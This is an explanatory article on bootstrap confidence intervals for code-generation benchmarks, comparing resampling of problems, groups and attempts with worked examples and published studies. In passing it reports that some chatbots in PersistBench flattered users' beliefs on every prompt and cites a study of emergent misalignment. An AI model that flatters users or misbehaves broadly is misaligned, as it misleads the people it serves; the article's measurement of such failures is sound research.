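# Bootstrap confidence intervals for code-generation benchmarks

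## How a code benchmark is scored and how a bootstrap interval is made

A code-generation benchmark is a set of programming tasks with automated tests. Researchers give each task to a language model, run the code it writes against the tests, and report the average success rate as the model's score. That score depends partly on luck, since other tasks, or a second try at the same tasks, would have given a somewhat different score. A confidence interval is a range around the score that expresses this uncertainty. The bootstrap, which the statistician Bradley Efron invented in 1977, computes such a range by simulation. A computer draws thousands of new data sets from the existing results and records how much the score varies across them.

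### From problem to score

A benchmark has N problems, each consisting of a task and its tests. The model produces K samples for each problem. A sample (or attempt) is one finished program or, for an agent that edits files and runs commands, one complete run. An execution is one run of a finished sample against the tests, and each sample has R executions. Usually R = 1, and the sample passes if it passes every test. If R is greater than 1, the analyst also needs a rule for combining the R outcomes into one result, such as taking the share of executions that pass.

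HumanEval, an early and widely copied benchmark, has 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) drew 200 samples for each problem, so N = 164, K = 200, and a full evaluation of one model requires generating 32,800 programs.

The usual headline number is pass@1, the chance that a single sample passes, averaged over problems. Its estimate is the average of the N problem-level pass rates, where each rate is the share of a problem's samples that pass. The table below shows invented data for two models, with four samples per model on each of ten problems. Each cell gives the number of passing samples, and later calculations reuse these data.

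| Problem | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Model Y | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.475 |

Pooling all 40 samples gives the same answer here, 22/40 = 0.55 for model X, but only because every problem has the same K. Suppose one problem has eight samples, all passing, and another has two, both failing. The mean of the pass rates is 0.5, but the pooled rate is 8/10 = 0.8, because pooling weights each problem by its number of samples. If samples are missing mostly on hard problems, pooling inflates the model's score.

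Some attempts may be missing from a benchmark's results. *CodeLift* (2026), which presents a method for training coding agents, planned eight attempts on each of 500 software issues, but two were missing for its own model and seven for a comparison model. As a check, it assumed the worst case for its own model, counting the comparison model's seven as passes and its own two as failures. The lead in pass@1 fell from 2.47 to 2.30 percentage points. Seven extra passes in 4,000 attempts would account for this drop of about 0.17 points, so the original figure seems to have already counted missing attempts as failures.

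Many papers also report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples passes, averaged over problems. It suits a user who can try several programs and keep whichever works. One could draw exactly k samples per problem and count the problems with any pass, but Chen and colleagues note that this can give a noisy number. They draw more samples than k and make use of the surplus. If c of the K samples on a problem pass, their estimate for that problem is

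$$1-\frac{\binom{K-c}{k}}{\binom{K}{k}}$$

where $\binom{K}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose k samples out of K. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain nothing but failures. Take K = 4, c = 1 and k = 2. There are six possible pairs, three of them all failures, so the estimate is 0.5. The benchmark's pass@k is the average of these estimates over the N problems. At k = 1 the formula reduces to c/K, which is the problem-level pass rate again.

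Chen and colleagues prove that the counting formula is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions it averages out to the true value. If the true pass rate on a problem is p, any particular set of k independent samples fails entirely with probability (1 − p)^k, and the fraction in the formula is the share of all available sets that do so. A shortcut is to plug the observed pass rate straight into 1 − (1 − c/K)^k, but Chen and colleagues show that this generally gives too low an estimate. For the same problem it gives 1 − 0.75² = 0.4375, which is lower than the counting formula's result. The shortcut in effect draws with replacement, so it can pick the same failed program twice and count it as two separate failures.

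Pass@10 also has to be calculated for each problem before averaging across problems. Chen and colleagues give three HumanEval problems on which a version of Codex, OpenAI's early code-writing model, passed with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With ten tries, the probabilities of at least one pass are almost 1, about 0.84 and only 0.05, which average to a pass@10 of roughly 0.63. Putting the average pass rate of 0.36 into 1 − (1 − p)^10 would instead give 0.99. Readers therefore can't work out pass@10 from a published pass@1, because the calculation needs the counts for each problem.

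### Where chance enters

A repeat of the study might use different problems. Even on the same problems, the model might write different programs, because it normally picks its words partly at random. An identical program might also pass once and fail the next time, for example if a busy machine pushes it over a time limit.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the problems as random draws from a larger, unseen population of problems and writes the score on problem i as

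$$s_i = x_i + \epsilon_i$$

Here x_i is the model's true average on problem i, and ε_i is the random variation from the particular answers sampled. The between-problem variance is how much the x_i differ across problems, and the within-problem variance is how much results vary between samples on the same problem. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the between-problem variance divided by the total variance. Codex's 0.9 and 0.005 are an example of very large differences between problems.

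Random variation in a model's answers can also change its score substantially. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested twelve combinations of model, supporting software and temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's word choice is. They ran each combination ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real GitHub issues. The gap between a combination's best and worst single-run scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores varied even at temperature 0, which should in theory remove the randomness. With one of the two sets of supporting software, the model Qwen3-32B ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% at that setting. On one issue from the Django web framework, two of its temperature-0 runs produced the same first 93 tokens (word fragments) and differed at the 94th. One run then put its patch in the wrong place and failed,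 while the other solved the issue.

Bjarnason and colleagues attribute this to the software that runs the model, where rounding and request batching can change the output, and to the environment, through tool execution and timing. Their ten runs can't separate randomness in writing a program from randomness in testing it, because every run wrote a new patch. Separating the two requires executing the same finished patch more than once (R > 1).

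### The bootstrap

The direct way to measure how much a score depends on luck would be to repeat the study many times with fresh data. The standard deviation of the resulting scores is the standard error. This is almost never practical, and for most benchmarks no second set of problems exists. In *Bootstrap Methods*, Efron (1979) proposed treating the observed data as if they were the population and drawing the repeated samples from them.

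For N results, one per problem, the procedure goes as follows.

1. Put the N results in a pool and give each the same chance, 1/N, of coming up.
2. Draw N results from the pool with replacement, so that the same result can come up more than once.
3. Recompute the score from the drawn results. This resampled data set, with its score, is one replicate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are B replicates.
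5. Sort the B scores and read off the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. The range between them is the 95% percentile interval. With B = 10,000 it runs from about the 250th score to about the 9,750th.

Results must be drawn with replacement, because otherwise every draw of N results would return the original data in a different order and the mean would never change. When ten results are resampled this way, any given result is missing from about 35% of replicates and appears two or more times in about 26%. *Computer-Intensive Methods in Statistics* (Diaconis and Efron, 1983) illustrates the procedure as copying each data point a billion times, shuffling all the copies, and dealing out new samples of the original size.

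In *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, Hesterberg (2014) bootstraps the mean commercial time in ten half-hours of television. The sample mean is 9.21 minutes. The means of 10,000 resamples cluster around that value, and the middle 95% of them, which form the percentile interval, run from 8.38 to 9.99. Hesterberg warns that percentile intervals are too narrow for samples this small, which matters for small benchmarks.

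The replicates estimate the spread of the score, but they centre on the observed score, not the true one. If the ten half-hours happened to be unusually heavy with commercials, the resamples will be too, on average. Raising B won't correct this, because it only reduces the noise added by the random drawing. Recent code evaluations use 10,000 or 20,000 replicates.

When each problem has one pass/fail result, a reader can check the simulation by hand. Efron's simplest example was this case, where a share p̂ of n results are passes and the bootstrap mean has variance p̂(1 − p̂)/n. *VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark of 1,006 competitive-programming problems, reports 27.24% for Claude Opus 4.7 on one of its tasks, with an interval of 24.6 to 30.0 from 20,000 replicates. The formula gives a standard error of 1.40 points, so an interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side runs from 24.5 to 30.0.

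The simulation is worth running when the score is more complicated than a simple share. For pass@k, only step 3 changes. *CodeLift* resampled its 500 issues with replacement 20,000 times, kept all eight attempts for every issue drawn, and computed intervals at k = 1, 2, 4 and 8 in the same way. The interval for its lead over the comparison model was about 3 points wide at pass@1 and about 6 at pass@8.

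Another way to turn replicates into an interval is the basic interval, which Shalizi (2024) prefers in *The Bootstrap*. It reflects the two percentiles around the observed score, so the lower limit is twice the score minus the upper percentile, and the upper limit is twice the score minus the lower percentile. This is done because replicates miss the observed score in roughly the way the observed score misses the truth, so if the replicates are too high, the estimate should be corrected downwards. For the television data this gives 8.43 to 10.04. Shalizi rates the percentile interval as easier to calculate but less accurate. For benchmarks, the percentile interval has the advantage that its limits are replicate scores, so they can't fall below 0 or rise above 1, whereas the limits of the basic interval can.

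### What the 95% means

The 95% describes the method rather than any particular interval. If a study were repeated many times and an interval built the same way each time, coverage would be the share of those intervals that contain the true value. A 95% method is supposed to have 95% coverage. One can test this by generating many data sets from an invented model with a known true score, bootstrapping each one, and counting how many of the intervals contain that score. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a study of automated checking of code and scientific results, did this for its own design with 400 simulated data sets and 600 resamples of each. Most papers assume the 95% without testing it.

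Suppose a paper reports a score of 0.55 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.65. Reading this as a 95% probability that the true score lies in that range is a natural mistake, which Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) call the Fundamental Confidence Fallacy in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*. They illustrate it with a contrived method for estimating a mean from two measurements. If the first measurement is larger, the interval is the whole number line; otherwise it is empty. The method has exactly 50% coverage, yet anyone who looks at the interval knows for certain whether it contains the true mean. Jerzy Neyman, who devised confidence intervals in the 1930s, had asked whether the stated probability applies to an interval already computed and wrote that the answer is "obviously in the negative."

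Assigning a probability to a particular interval requires a prior distribution, which states how plausible each possible true score was before the data came in. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (2016) makes this point and also corrects the misreading that 95% of future estimates will fall inside the present interval. For two independent studies of equal precision, the chance that the second estimate falls inside the first study's 95% interval is 83%. A lab that repeated an evaluation on a fresh, equally large set of problems should therefore expect the new score to fall outside the first interval about one time in six, even if that interval was perfectly calibrated.

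These misreadings are very common. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies of how people interpret statistical results. In one, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a confidence interval, and only about 2% recognised all six as false. More experienced respondents did no better. Critics have disputed the questionnaire's wording, so the 2% figure may overstate the problem, but other surveys in the review also found high error rates.

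Even when a 95% interval is read correctly, the 95% holds only if the assumptions behind the interval do. The main assumption of a bootstrap is that the resampling imitates the way the data arose, which Hesterberg gives as the normal rule for how to draw samples. Benchmark papers disagree about what that requires. *VeriContest* resamples problems and states that its intervals leave out variation from repeated model calls, while the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a code-writing model, resamples both the questions and the repeated answers to each.

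## Resampling whole problems

The main reason to resample whole problems is that a benchmark score is useful as evidence about similar problems. A developer who reads that a model passes 55% of a benchmark rarely needs those particular programs, but will bring similar problems to the model later. The benchmark is then a sample, and the uncertainty is in how much the score could have differed with other problems in it. Miller therefore treats the problems as draws from a larger population, and the model's average over that population is the skill the benchmark is meant to measure.

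Extra samples can't replace extra problems. If model X, from the invented data in the previous section, wrote a million programs for each of its ten problems, an analyst would know its ten pass rates almost exactly but would still have only ten pieces of evidence about how it would do on an eleventh problem. Unlike results on separately chosen problems, two samples on one problem share its difficulty, wording and tests, so the second largely repeats the information in the first. Hesterberg's rule is that resampling should imitate the way the data arose, so the bootstrap should draw problems.

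### The procedure

Each replicate draws N problems with replacement and includes all the samples for each drawn problem. The job-search company Indeed, whose engineers compared five resampling schemes in simulations, recommends this one on its engineering blog.

```
for each problem i:
    rate[i] = passing samples / all samples

repeat B times:
    draw N problem numbers from 1..N, with replacement
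    replicate score = mean of rate[i] over the drawn numbers

sort the B replicate scores
report the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles
```

For model X, one resample might draw problems 3, 3, 7, 10, 1, 5, 8, 2, 10 and 6. Problems 3 and 10 count twice, problems 4 and 9 are left out, and the replicate's score is 0.575.

The bootstrap keeps all of a problem's samples together, so the problem's pass rate and pass@k estimate are the same in every replicate and need to be computed only once. It then resamples just N numbers, one per problem, however many programs the model wrote.

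*Speculative Correction* (2026), a study of a faster way to generate text, ran some problems under more random seeds than others. It therefore averages the repeats for each problem before resampling, so that problems with extra samples gain no extra weight.

### Why the samples inside a problem stay put

This procedure may seem to ignore the luck in the model's sampling, because no replicate ever changes the four results on a problem. But that luck is already present in the observed pass rates. Write ȳ_i for the observed pass rate on problem i and σ_i² for the variance of a single sample around the true rate x_i. The law of total variance splits the variance of a quantity into the variance of its group averages and the average variance inside the groups. Applied here, it gives

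$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar y_i)=\mathrm{Var}(x_i)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{K}$$

The first term on the right is the between-problem variance. The second is the within-problem variance divided by the number of samples. Since the score is the mean of N independent pass rates, its variance is this sum divided by N. The problem-level bootstrap estimates that variance as

$$\frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\bar y_i-\bar y)^2$$

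where ȳ is the score. The formula uses the observed rates, so whatever sampling noise they contain goes into the result.

Suppose all ten problems were equally hard, each with a true pass rate of 0.55. With four samples per problem, the observed rates would still vary by chance, with a variance of 0.55 × 0.45 / 4 = 0.062. A bootstrap over problems would include that variation and give a standard error of about √(0.062/10) = 0.079, even though the problems don't differ in difficulty. Also resampling the samples within each drawn problem would add the same noise again, which is Indeed's objection to the two-level bootstrap.

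Model X's ten pass rates have a mean of 0.55 and a mean squared deviation of 0.1475, so the standard error is √(0.1475/10) = 0.121. An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the mean runs from 0.31 to 0.79. About a fifth of the 0.1475 is sampling noise, and the rest comes from differences between problems.

The algebra also holds with one sample per problem. Such data can't show how much of the variance comes from sampling, but the interval includes that part anyway. The intervals in *VeriContest* therefore include variation from repeated model calls, at least when the noise affects each problem separately, although the paper states that they leave it out. The method does miss chance effects shared by a whole run. If an overloaded server makes programs time out all afternoon, every pass rate falls together, and the spread between problems won't reveal it.

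### The cost of counting samples as independent

Treating model X's 40 samples as independent results would give a standard error of √(0.55 × 0.45 / 40) = 0.079, which is about a third too small, and would narrow the interval to 0.40–0.70. Miller warns that a standard error pooled in this way is inconsistent, meaning that it doesn't converge to the right value as data accumulate. With 400 samples on each of the ten problems, it would fall to 0.008, even though the extra samples would add little evidence about other problems.

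The size of the error depends on K and on the intraclass correlation, ρ. From Indeed's variance formula, the correct standard error is larger than the pooled one by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

If problems don't differ, ρ is 0 and pooling does no harm. If the model either always or never solves each problem, ρ is 1, the factor is √K, and the repeats add no information. Model X has a ρ of roughly 0.5, which gives a factor of about 1.6.

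Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, reports both kinds of interval for the same runs. The study planted defects in 25 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) and had AI agents try to repair each one five times, with and without reports from a checker that the author's company sells. Without the checker, Claude Fable 5.1 produced a repair that compiled and kept the feature in 45% of its 125 runs. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for a proportion of independent results, is 36% to 54%. Resampling the pull requests gives 28% to 62%, which is almost twice as wide and implies a ρ of about 0.6. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the Wilson interval is 19% to 34% and the resampled interval is 11% to 41%. Wynter treats the pull request as the unit because its five runs share its difficulty and were run back to back, and considers the wider interval the better guide to new pull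 requests.

Treating samples from the same problem as independent causes a larger error when there are more samples per problem. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studies how training a model on narrow bad advice makes it misbehave more widely. Its main comparisons include 50 answers to each of eight core questions, or 400 answers, but Nadaf takes the question as the unit because answers to the same question are correlated. If ρ were 0.5, treating the 50 answers per question as independent would make the standard error about five times too small.

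### Intervals in published studies

Repeated runs can agree closely even when resampling whole problems gives a wide confidence interval. In *Let Execution Do the Teaching*, Mishra, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) trained a coding model on exercises graded by running the code. They ran four trials of each successive version on 26 C++ tasks, then resampled the tasks 100,000 times, keeping each task's four outcomes together. In every trial, a version called Synth v1 solved 9 or 10 tasks in the first round of testing, but its 95% interval ran from 5.75 to 13.5 tasks, or 22% to 52%.

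Given the steady totals, a fifth trial on the same 26 tasks would probably again come out near 9 or 10, whereas the interval describes how the total might vary with 26 other tasks of the same kind. Results on individual tasks were also less steady than the totals. Synth v1 solved Gigasecond and Sublist in three trials out of four, and a phone-number task in only one.

The first-round totals of a reference model called Luna varied from 5 to 9, with a standard deviation about three times that of Synth v1, yet Luna's interval was narrower than Synth v1's, at 3.25 to 9.5. Variation between trials is therefore a poor guide to the width of a problem-level interval, which also depends on how unevenly a model's successes are spread over the tasks.

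Mishra and colleagues also bootstrap a ratio called conditional recovery, the share of first-round failures that a model fixes after seeing the test results. Synth v1 fixed 10 of 66, or 15.2%, with a bootstrap interval of 7.4% to 24.4%. Each replicate drops some tasks and repeats others, which can change both the 10 and the 66, so the program has to recompute the fraction each time.

Mishra and colleagues' best-scoring version averaged 11.75 tasks in the first round, with an interval of 8 to 15.5. That result comes from its best four trials, and six of the 26 tasks had also appeared in its training. Resampling tasks does not correct for this selection or overlap, as they acknowledge.

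Code benchmarks with more problems use the same method. *DualGauge* (2025) tests whether generated code is both correct and secure, and resamples its problems 5,000 times. GPT-5, the strongest model it tested, reached 14.8% on this joint measure in Python, with an interval from 10.6% to 19.3%. The weakest, Codestral-22B, scored 3.7%, with an interval from 1.6% to 6.1%.

Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024) measured the two sources of noise separately in *CRUXEval*, a benchmark of 800 short Python functions. Models predict a function's output or find an input that produces a given output. The choice of functions contributed noise of about 1.5 percentage points for each model, and the model's own sampling contributed about 0.2. Independent sources of noise add as squares, so the total is 1.51 points, barely more than the noise from the choice of functions alone. The sampling noise is small partly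 because most models answered each question 100 times. Gu and colleagues computed their published intervals from 10,000 bootstrap samples of the functions.

Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning behind the method most fully in *PersistBench*, a study of chatbots. They test whether models misuse stored facts about a user, for example by bringing them into an unrelated conversation or by flattering the user's beliefs. For each of these two risks, they collect three replies to each of 200 prompts and count a prompt as a failure if any reply is bad. They assume that the way the prompts were generated makes them independent and identically distributed, which justifies drawing prompts with replacement. Replies to the same prompt are likely to fail in the same way, so they are not independent, and each drawn prompt therefore keeps all three. With 1,000 replicates, the interval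 for GPT-5.2's 4.0% failure rate on the first risk is 1.5% to 7.0%.

On the second risk, flattery, several models failed on all 200 prompts. The intervals for their failure rates ran from 100% to 100% because every resample of identical results is the same. Wynter also got a zero-width interval when an agent succeeded in all 125 runs on one measure, and warns that this reflects the sample and doesn't imply certainty about new cases.

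### When problems come in groups

Sometimes a single problem is too small a unit to resample. *CRUXEval-X* (2024) translates the Python functions of CRUXEval into 19 other programming languages. Its roughly 19,000 test cases derive from at most 800 original functions, and a model that misunderstands a function in Java may well misunderstand it in Rust. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that results on this benchmark correlate strongly across languages. The independent unit is therefore the original function with all its translations.

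Miller measured the effect of such grouping by comparing ordinary standard errors with clustered ones, which allow for correlation within groups. The two agree when results within a group are unrelated, but if a model always gets a group's questions all right or all wrong, the group counts as a single observation. The benchmarks Miller analysed fall between these extremes. None of them tests code, but MGSM, a set of school mathematics questions translated into several languages, is built much like CRUXEval-X.

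In Lit2Test, the benchmark from *What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), four models proposed research ideas from each of 200 sets of related papers. Each set yields six head-to-head comparisons between models, or 1,200 in total. Resampling the 200 sets made the intervals 11–27% wider than resampling the 1,200 comparisons, but the ranking of the models stayed the same in all 10,000 replicates.

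| Benchmark | What a group shares | Items | Groups | Grouped error ÷ ungrouped error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | a reading passage | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | a question in several languages | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | a reading passage | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 |
| Lit2Test | a set of research papers | 1,200 | 200 | 1.11–1.27 |

The first three ratios compare standard errors, and the last compares interval widths. The ratios vary partly because group sizes differ. DROP has about 16 questions per passage and RACE-H has only about three, so a shared passage affects a DROP score much more.

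For coding agents, the most common group is a repository, whose issues share an architecture, coding style and test suite. *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), a benchmark of gaps in descriptions of research ideas, draws some of its cases from GitHub issues. It warns that treating related cases as fully independent may understate the uncertainty, and resamples whole repositories, papers or projects 10,000 times.

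To resample groups instead of single problems, the program draws groups with replacement and includes every problem in each drawn group, along with all of that problem's samples. The variance argument still holds because the variation between groups already includes both the differences between problems within them and the sampling noise. Groups usually differ in size, so the number of problems varies between replicates, and the program must divide by the number drawn in each one. Averaging the group averages instead would change the score, because a repository with three issues would count as much as one with a hundred.

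Al Awad and Ivanov (2026), in *Cost-Effective Repository Exploration for Agentic Issue Localization*, show that a conclusion can depend on whether one resamples issues or repositories. They asked models to find the files that developers had changed to resolve an issue, using 499 SWE-bench Verified issues from only 12 repositories and a second set of 500 issues from 153 repositories. On the SWE-bench issues, Qwen3-30B was 8.2 percentage points behind the best model at placing a correct file among its first three guesses. The interval for that gap was 4.6 to 11.8 points when they resampled issues, but it included zero when they resampled repositories. On the set with 153 repositories, the intervals for the corresponding gaps of all four cheaper models excluded zero under both methods.

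Many code benchmarks have this structure. *DistDebug-Bench* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to locate the faulty code behind 120 failures in distributed systems, which are programs that run across many machines. It averages the results of three attempts on each bug and then resamples the bugs. But the 120 bugs come from only 11 systems, so the intervals may be too narrow for predicting performance on other systems.

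Whether to resample issues or repositories depends on how the results will be used. A company that will use an agent only on the 12 repositories in the benchmark can resample issues within each repository, because its set of repositories is fixed. A company with its own code base needs to know how results vary from one repository to another, and 12 repositories provide little evidence of that variation, however many issues each contains.

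### Problems that nobody drew at random

The weakness of resampling whole problems is that benchmark problems are rarely a random sample from any population. Indeed lists random inputs as the first assumption of its method, meaning that they must be an independent sample from the target distribution and that any filtering must match that target. HumanEval's problems are hand-written exercises. Jiang and colleagues chose bugs that were already fixed, that had affected users, and whose causes they could label precisely, and they generally left out fixes of more than 100 changed lines. Those choices are sensible for a benchmark, but the bugs a working engineer meets haven't been selected in the same way.

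PersistBench is even further from a random draw. Pulipaka and colleagues used a search algorithm that repeatedly modified prompts and favoured those that made models fail. For the first risk, the search produced 875 candidates. Tests on three further models and the removal of near-duplicates cut these to 251. Human reviewers accepted 204, and 200 went into the benchmark. In a check on five models, the tests and de-duplication raised the average failure rate by about 15 percentage points. At best, the prompts are independent, identically distributed draws from the output of this search, not from ordinary conversations. Even that is doubtful, because the search builds new prompts by varying earlier ones.

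CRUXEval is a rare benchmark whose problems were drawn at random from an actual larger pool. Gu and colleagues had a model, Code Llama 34B, generate 102,000 functions, filtered out the unsuitable ones and picked 800 at random from the rest. Many of these functions are related, since all of them build on just 69 operations from Python's standard library. But the functions were picked one by one, so the single function is still the right unit to resample for that population. The interval is then a range for the score on the whole filtered pool, though its short synthetic functions are very different from the code that most developers write.

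Defenders of the method can interpret its intervals more modestly. When Indeed applied its bootstrap to a multiple-choice benchmark, it treated the questions as a sample from a "hypothetical super-population of similarly challenging problems filtered the same way" and interpreted the interval as a measure of sensitivity to the particular questions included. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026), which resamples 12 families of related code-review cases, likewise describes its intervals as showing stability across types of concern, "not population inference". Under this interpretation, a wide interval still indicates that a score depends heavily on which problems were included, but it no longer supports a precise claim about problems outside the benchmark.

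Anyone who repeats HumanEval next year will use the same 164 problems, and only the generated programs will be new. If the larger population of problems is imaginary, an analyst could reasonably keep the problems fixed and measure only the variation that a repeat would produce.

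## Resampling attempts on a fixed set of problems

Analysts who resample only the attempts treat a benchmark as a fixed test rather than a sample of problems. Every model attempts the same problems, and a published score describes performance on that set. Since a rerun would change only the generated programs, the interval should cover only the random variation in those programs.

Suppose a developer rewords the instructions for model X and reruns the ten problems to check whether the new wording lowered the model's score. The problem-level interval for X, 0.31 to 0.79, is almost useless for this. Most of its width comes from differences in difficulty between problems, and both runs use the same problems.

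Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, is consistent with this view because it ties each score to a version of its task list. A new first digit in the version number, as in version 4.0, means that the tasks or the agents' working conditions have changed and every model must be rerun. A new second digit means that only the grading has changed, so the old runs need regrading. A new third digit leaves old results valid.

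### The procedure and its variance

The attempt-level bootstrap keeps all N problems in every replicate and redraws the samples inside each one.

```
repeat B times:
    for each problem i:
        draw K results from problem i's own K results, with replacement
        rate[i] = passes drawn / K
    replicate score = mean of rate[i] over all N problems

sort the B replicate scores
report the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles
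```

One replicate for model X might have 4, 4, 4, 2, 3, 1, 1, 2, 0 and 0 passes on problems 1 to 10, for a score of 21/40 = 0.525. Problems 1 to 3 score 1 in every replicate and problems 9 and 10 score 0, because the four original attempts at each of these problems all had the same result.

If a problem's observed pass rate is p̂_i, a redrawn rate has variance p̂_i(1 − p̂_i)/K. The score is the mean of N such rates, drawn independently, so its variance is the mean of their variances divided by N:

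$$\frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)}{K}$$

Five of model X's problems have mixed results. For four of them p̂(1 − p̂) is 0.1875 and for the fifth it is 0.25, so the average over all ten problems is 0.1. Dividing this by K = 4 and then by N = 10 gives a variance of 0.0025. The standard error is therefore 0.050, and the interval of ±1.96 standard errors is 0.45 to 0.65. Resampling problems gave a standard error of 0.121.

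The two standard errors differ because the attempt-level bootstrap includes the sampling-noise term in the law of total variance but omits the between-problem term. More samples per problem widen the gap. With 400, the attempt-level standard error would fall to about 0.006, while the problem-level one would stay near 0.11.

Resampling from all 40 results pooled together gives the standard error of 0.079 from the previous section. That is too large for these ten problems, because the mix of easy and hard problems changes between resamples, and too small for new problems.

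### Why the interval is too narrow when K is small

A problem whose samples all pass or all fail adds nothing to the bootstrap variance, however few samples there are. This applies to half of model X's problems. Yet four passes out of four are weak evidence of a perfect pass rate, since a model with a true rate of only 0.47 would pass all four about one time in twenty. With one sample per problem, no problem can have mixed results, so the interval has zero width.

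The formula is also too small on average, because it uses observed pass rates where it needs true ones. The square of a noisy rate is on average larger than the square of the true rate p, by p(1 − p)/K. Subtracting that excess gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat p(1-\hat p)]=p(1-p)\,\frac{K-1}{K}$$

| Samples per problem (K) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimated variance ÷ true variance | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
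| Shortfall in the standard error | 100% | 29% | 18% | 13% | 11% | 4% |

The factor (K − 1)/K already includes the effect of the all-pass and all-fail problems. For example, if a problem has a true pass rate of 0.9 and K = 4, all four samples pass about 66% of the time, and the estimate of p(1 − p) is then 0. In most other cases three pass, and the estimate is 0.1875, about twice the true value of 0.09. The average over all outcomes is 0.0675, exactly three quarters of the true value.

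Multiplying the standard error by √(K/(K − 1)) therefore corrects for both on average. Drawing K − 1 results from each problem instead of K has the same effect. Model X's standard error rises from 0.050 to 0.058. The correction can't help when K = 1 or when no problem has both passes and failures, and it is unreliable when only a handful of problems do, because the estimate depends on those few.

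The corrected interval is a range for the score that model X would approach on these ten problems with unlimited samples. It does not predict the score of the next run. A rerun with four new samples per problem would have its own sampling error, so the difference between the two scores has a standard error of √2 × 0.058 = 0.082. Even if the model has not changed, a developer should expect the new score to fall between about 0.39 and 0.71.

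### Who reports this interval

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) describe the method in an appendix to *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*. They ran an agent 12 times on each task in three sets of security exercises (36, 40 and 200 tasks) and drew 5,000 replicates. They name two sources of variance, the repeated runs and the differing difficulty of the tasks. They leave out the variance from difficulty because its distribution is "constant for all experiments".

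That reason is good when the aim is to compare versions of one agent on the same tasks, as theirs mostly is, but it is weaker for leaving difficulty out of an interval around a single success rate. The choice of tasks in the set of 36 also depended partly on chance, because Wei and colleagues drew them at random, within bands of difficulty, from 90 usable ones.

Their scores are pass@k for k from 1 to 10, and redrawing attempts can lower the replicate scores on average, a shift that the problem-level bootstrap avoids. Each replicate changes the number of passes on a task and then applies the counting formula of Chen and colleagues. Because that formula is unbiased, the replicates for a task average 1 − (1 − c/K)^k, which is the shortcut that Chen and colleagues reject as too low. For a task that the agent solved once in 12 runs, the estimated pass@10 is 0.83, but the replicates average 0.58.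 If many tasks are like this, a percentile interval sits too low and may exclude the reported score. An analyst can avoid the shift by taking only the standard error from the replicates and centring the interval on the observed score.

Redrawing attempts also assumes that they are interchangeable. In one technique that Wei and colleagues test, each attempt starts from instructions revised after the previous failure, so the order matters. For that technique, they resample stored pass@k values instead of recomputing pass@k from redrawn attempts.

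OpenAI used the attempt-level bootstrap in several of its system cards, which describe a new model's testing and risks. The *o3-mini system card* (January 2025) describes the procedure for pass@1: "we treat the dataset as fixed and only resample attempts". This is meant to convey how much the evaluation results vary. The *o3 and o4-mini system card* (April 2025) and the *GPT-5* card (August 2025) describe the same procedure. The matching passage in the *GPT-5.4 Thinking* card (March 2026) doesn't mention confidence intervals.

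All three 2025 cards warn that the intervals can be too narrow when a pass rate is near 0% or 100% and there are few attempts. The attempts may then all have the same result, so resampling them produces no variation. The cards also warn that the method can understate uncertainty for very small datasets because it omits variation between problems.

The warning about small datasets is too mild. Both standard errors shrink with the square root of N, so their ratio is the same for a benchmark of any size. With a thousand problems and the same mix of pass rates as model X's ten, the standard error would be 0.0050 when resampling attempts and 0.0121 when resampling problems. The gap is smaller in percentage points on a large benchmark, but the attempt-level interval is still less than half as wide as the problem-level interval.

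Terminal-Bench has tied its error bars to repeated runs from the start. Its first published results averaged most agents' accuracy over multiple runs and described the bars as representing "statistical certainty". The leaderboard for version 2.1 uses five attempts per task and prints a margin beside each score, such as 83.4% ± 2.2 for GPT-5.5 and 83.1% ± 2.0 for Claude 5 Fable, each running in its own developer's coding agent. *Agentic Coding*, a results page from Snorkel AI, which contributed to version 4.0, says the margins there reflect run-to-run variance.

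### The objection that the choice of problems matters

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, objects that error bars based on reruns leave out what may be the largest source of uncertainty. Wang distinguishes prediction noise, which is the randomness in the model's answers, from data noise, which is the randomness in the choice of questions. Repeating an evaluation on the same questions can reveal only prediction noise. Wang cites a 2026 paper by Merrill and colleagues on Terminal-Bench as one example of work that considers only this kind of noise.

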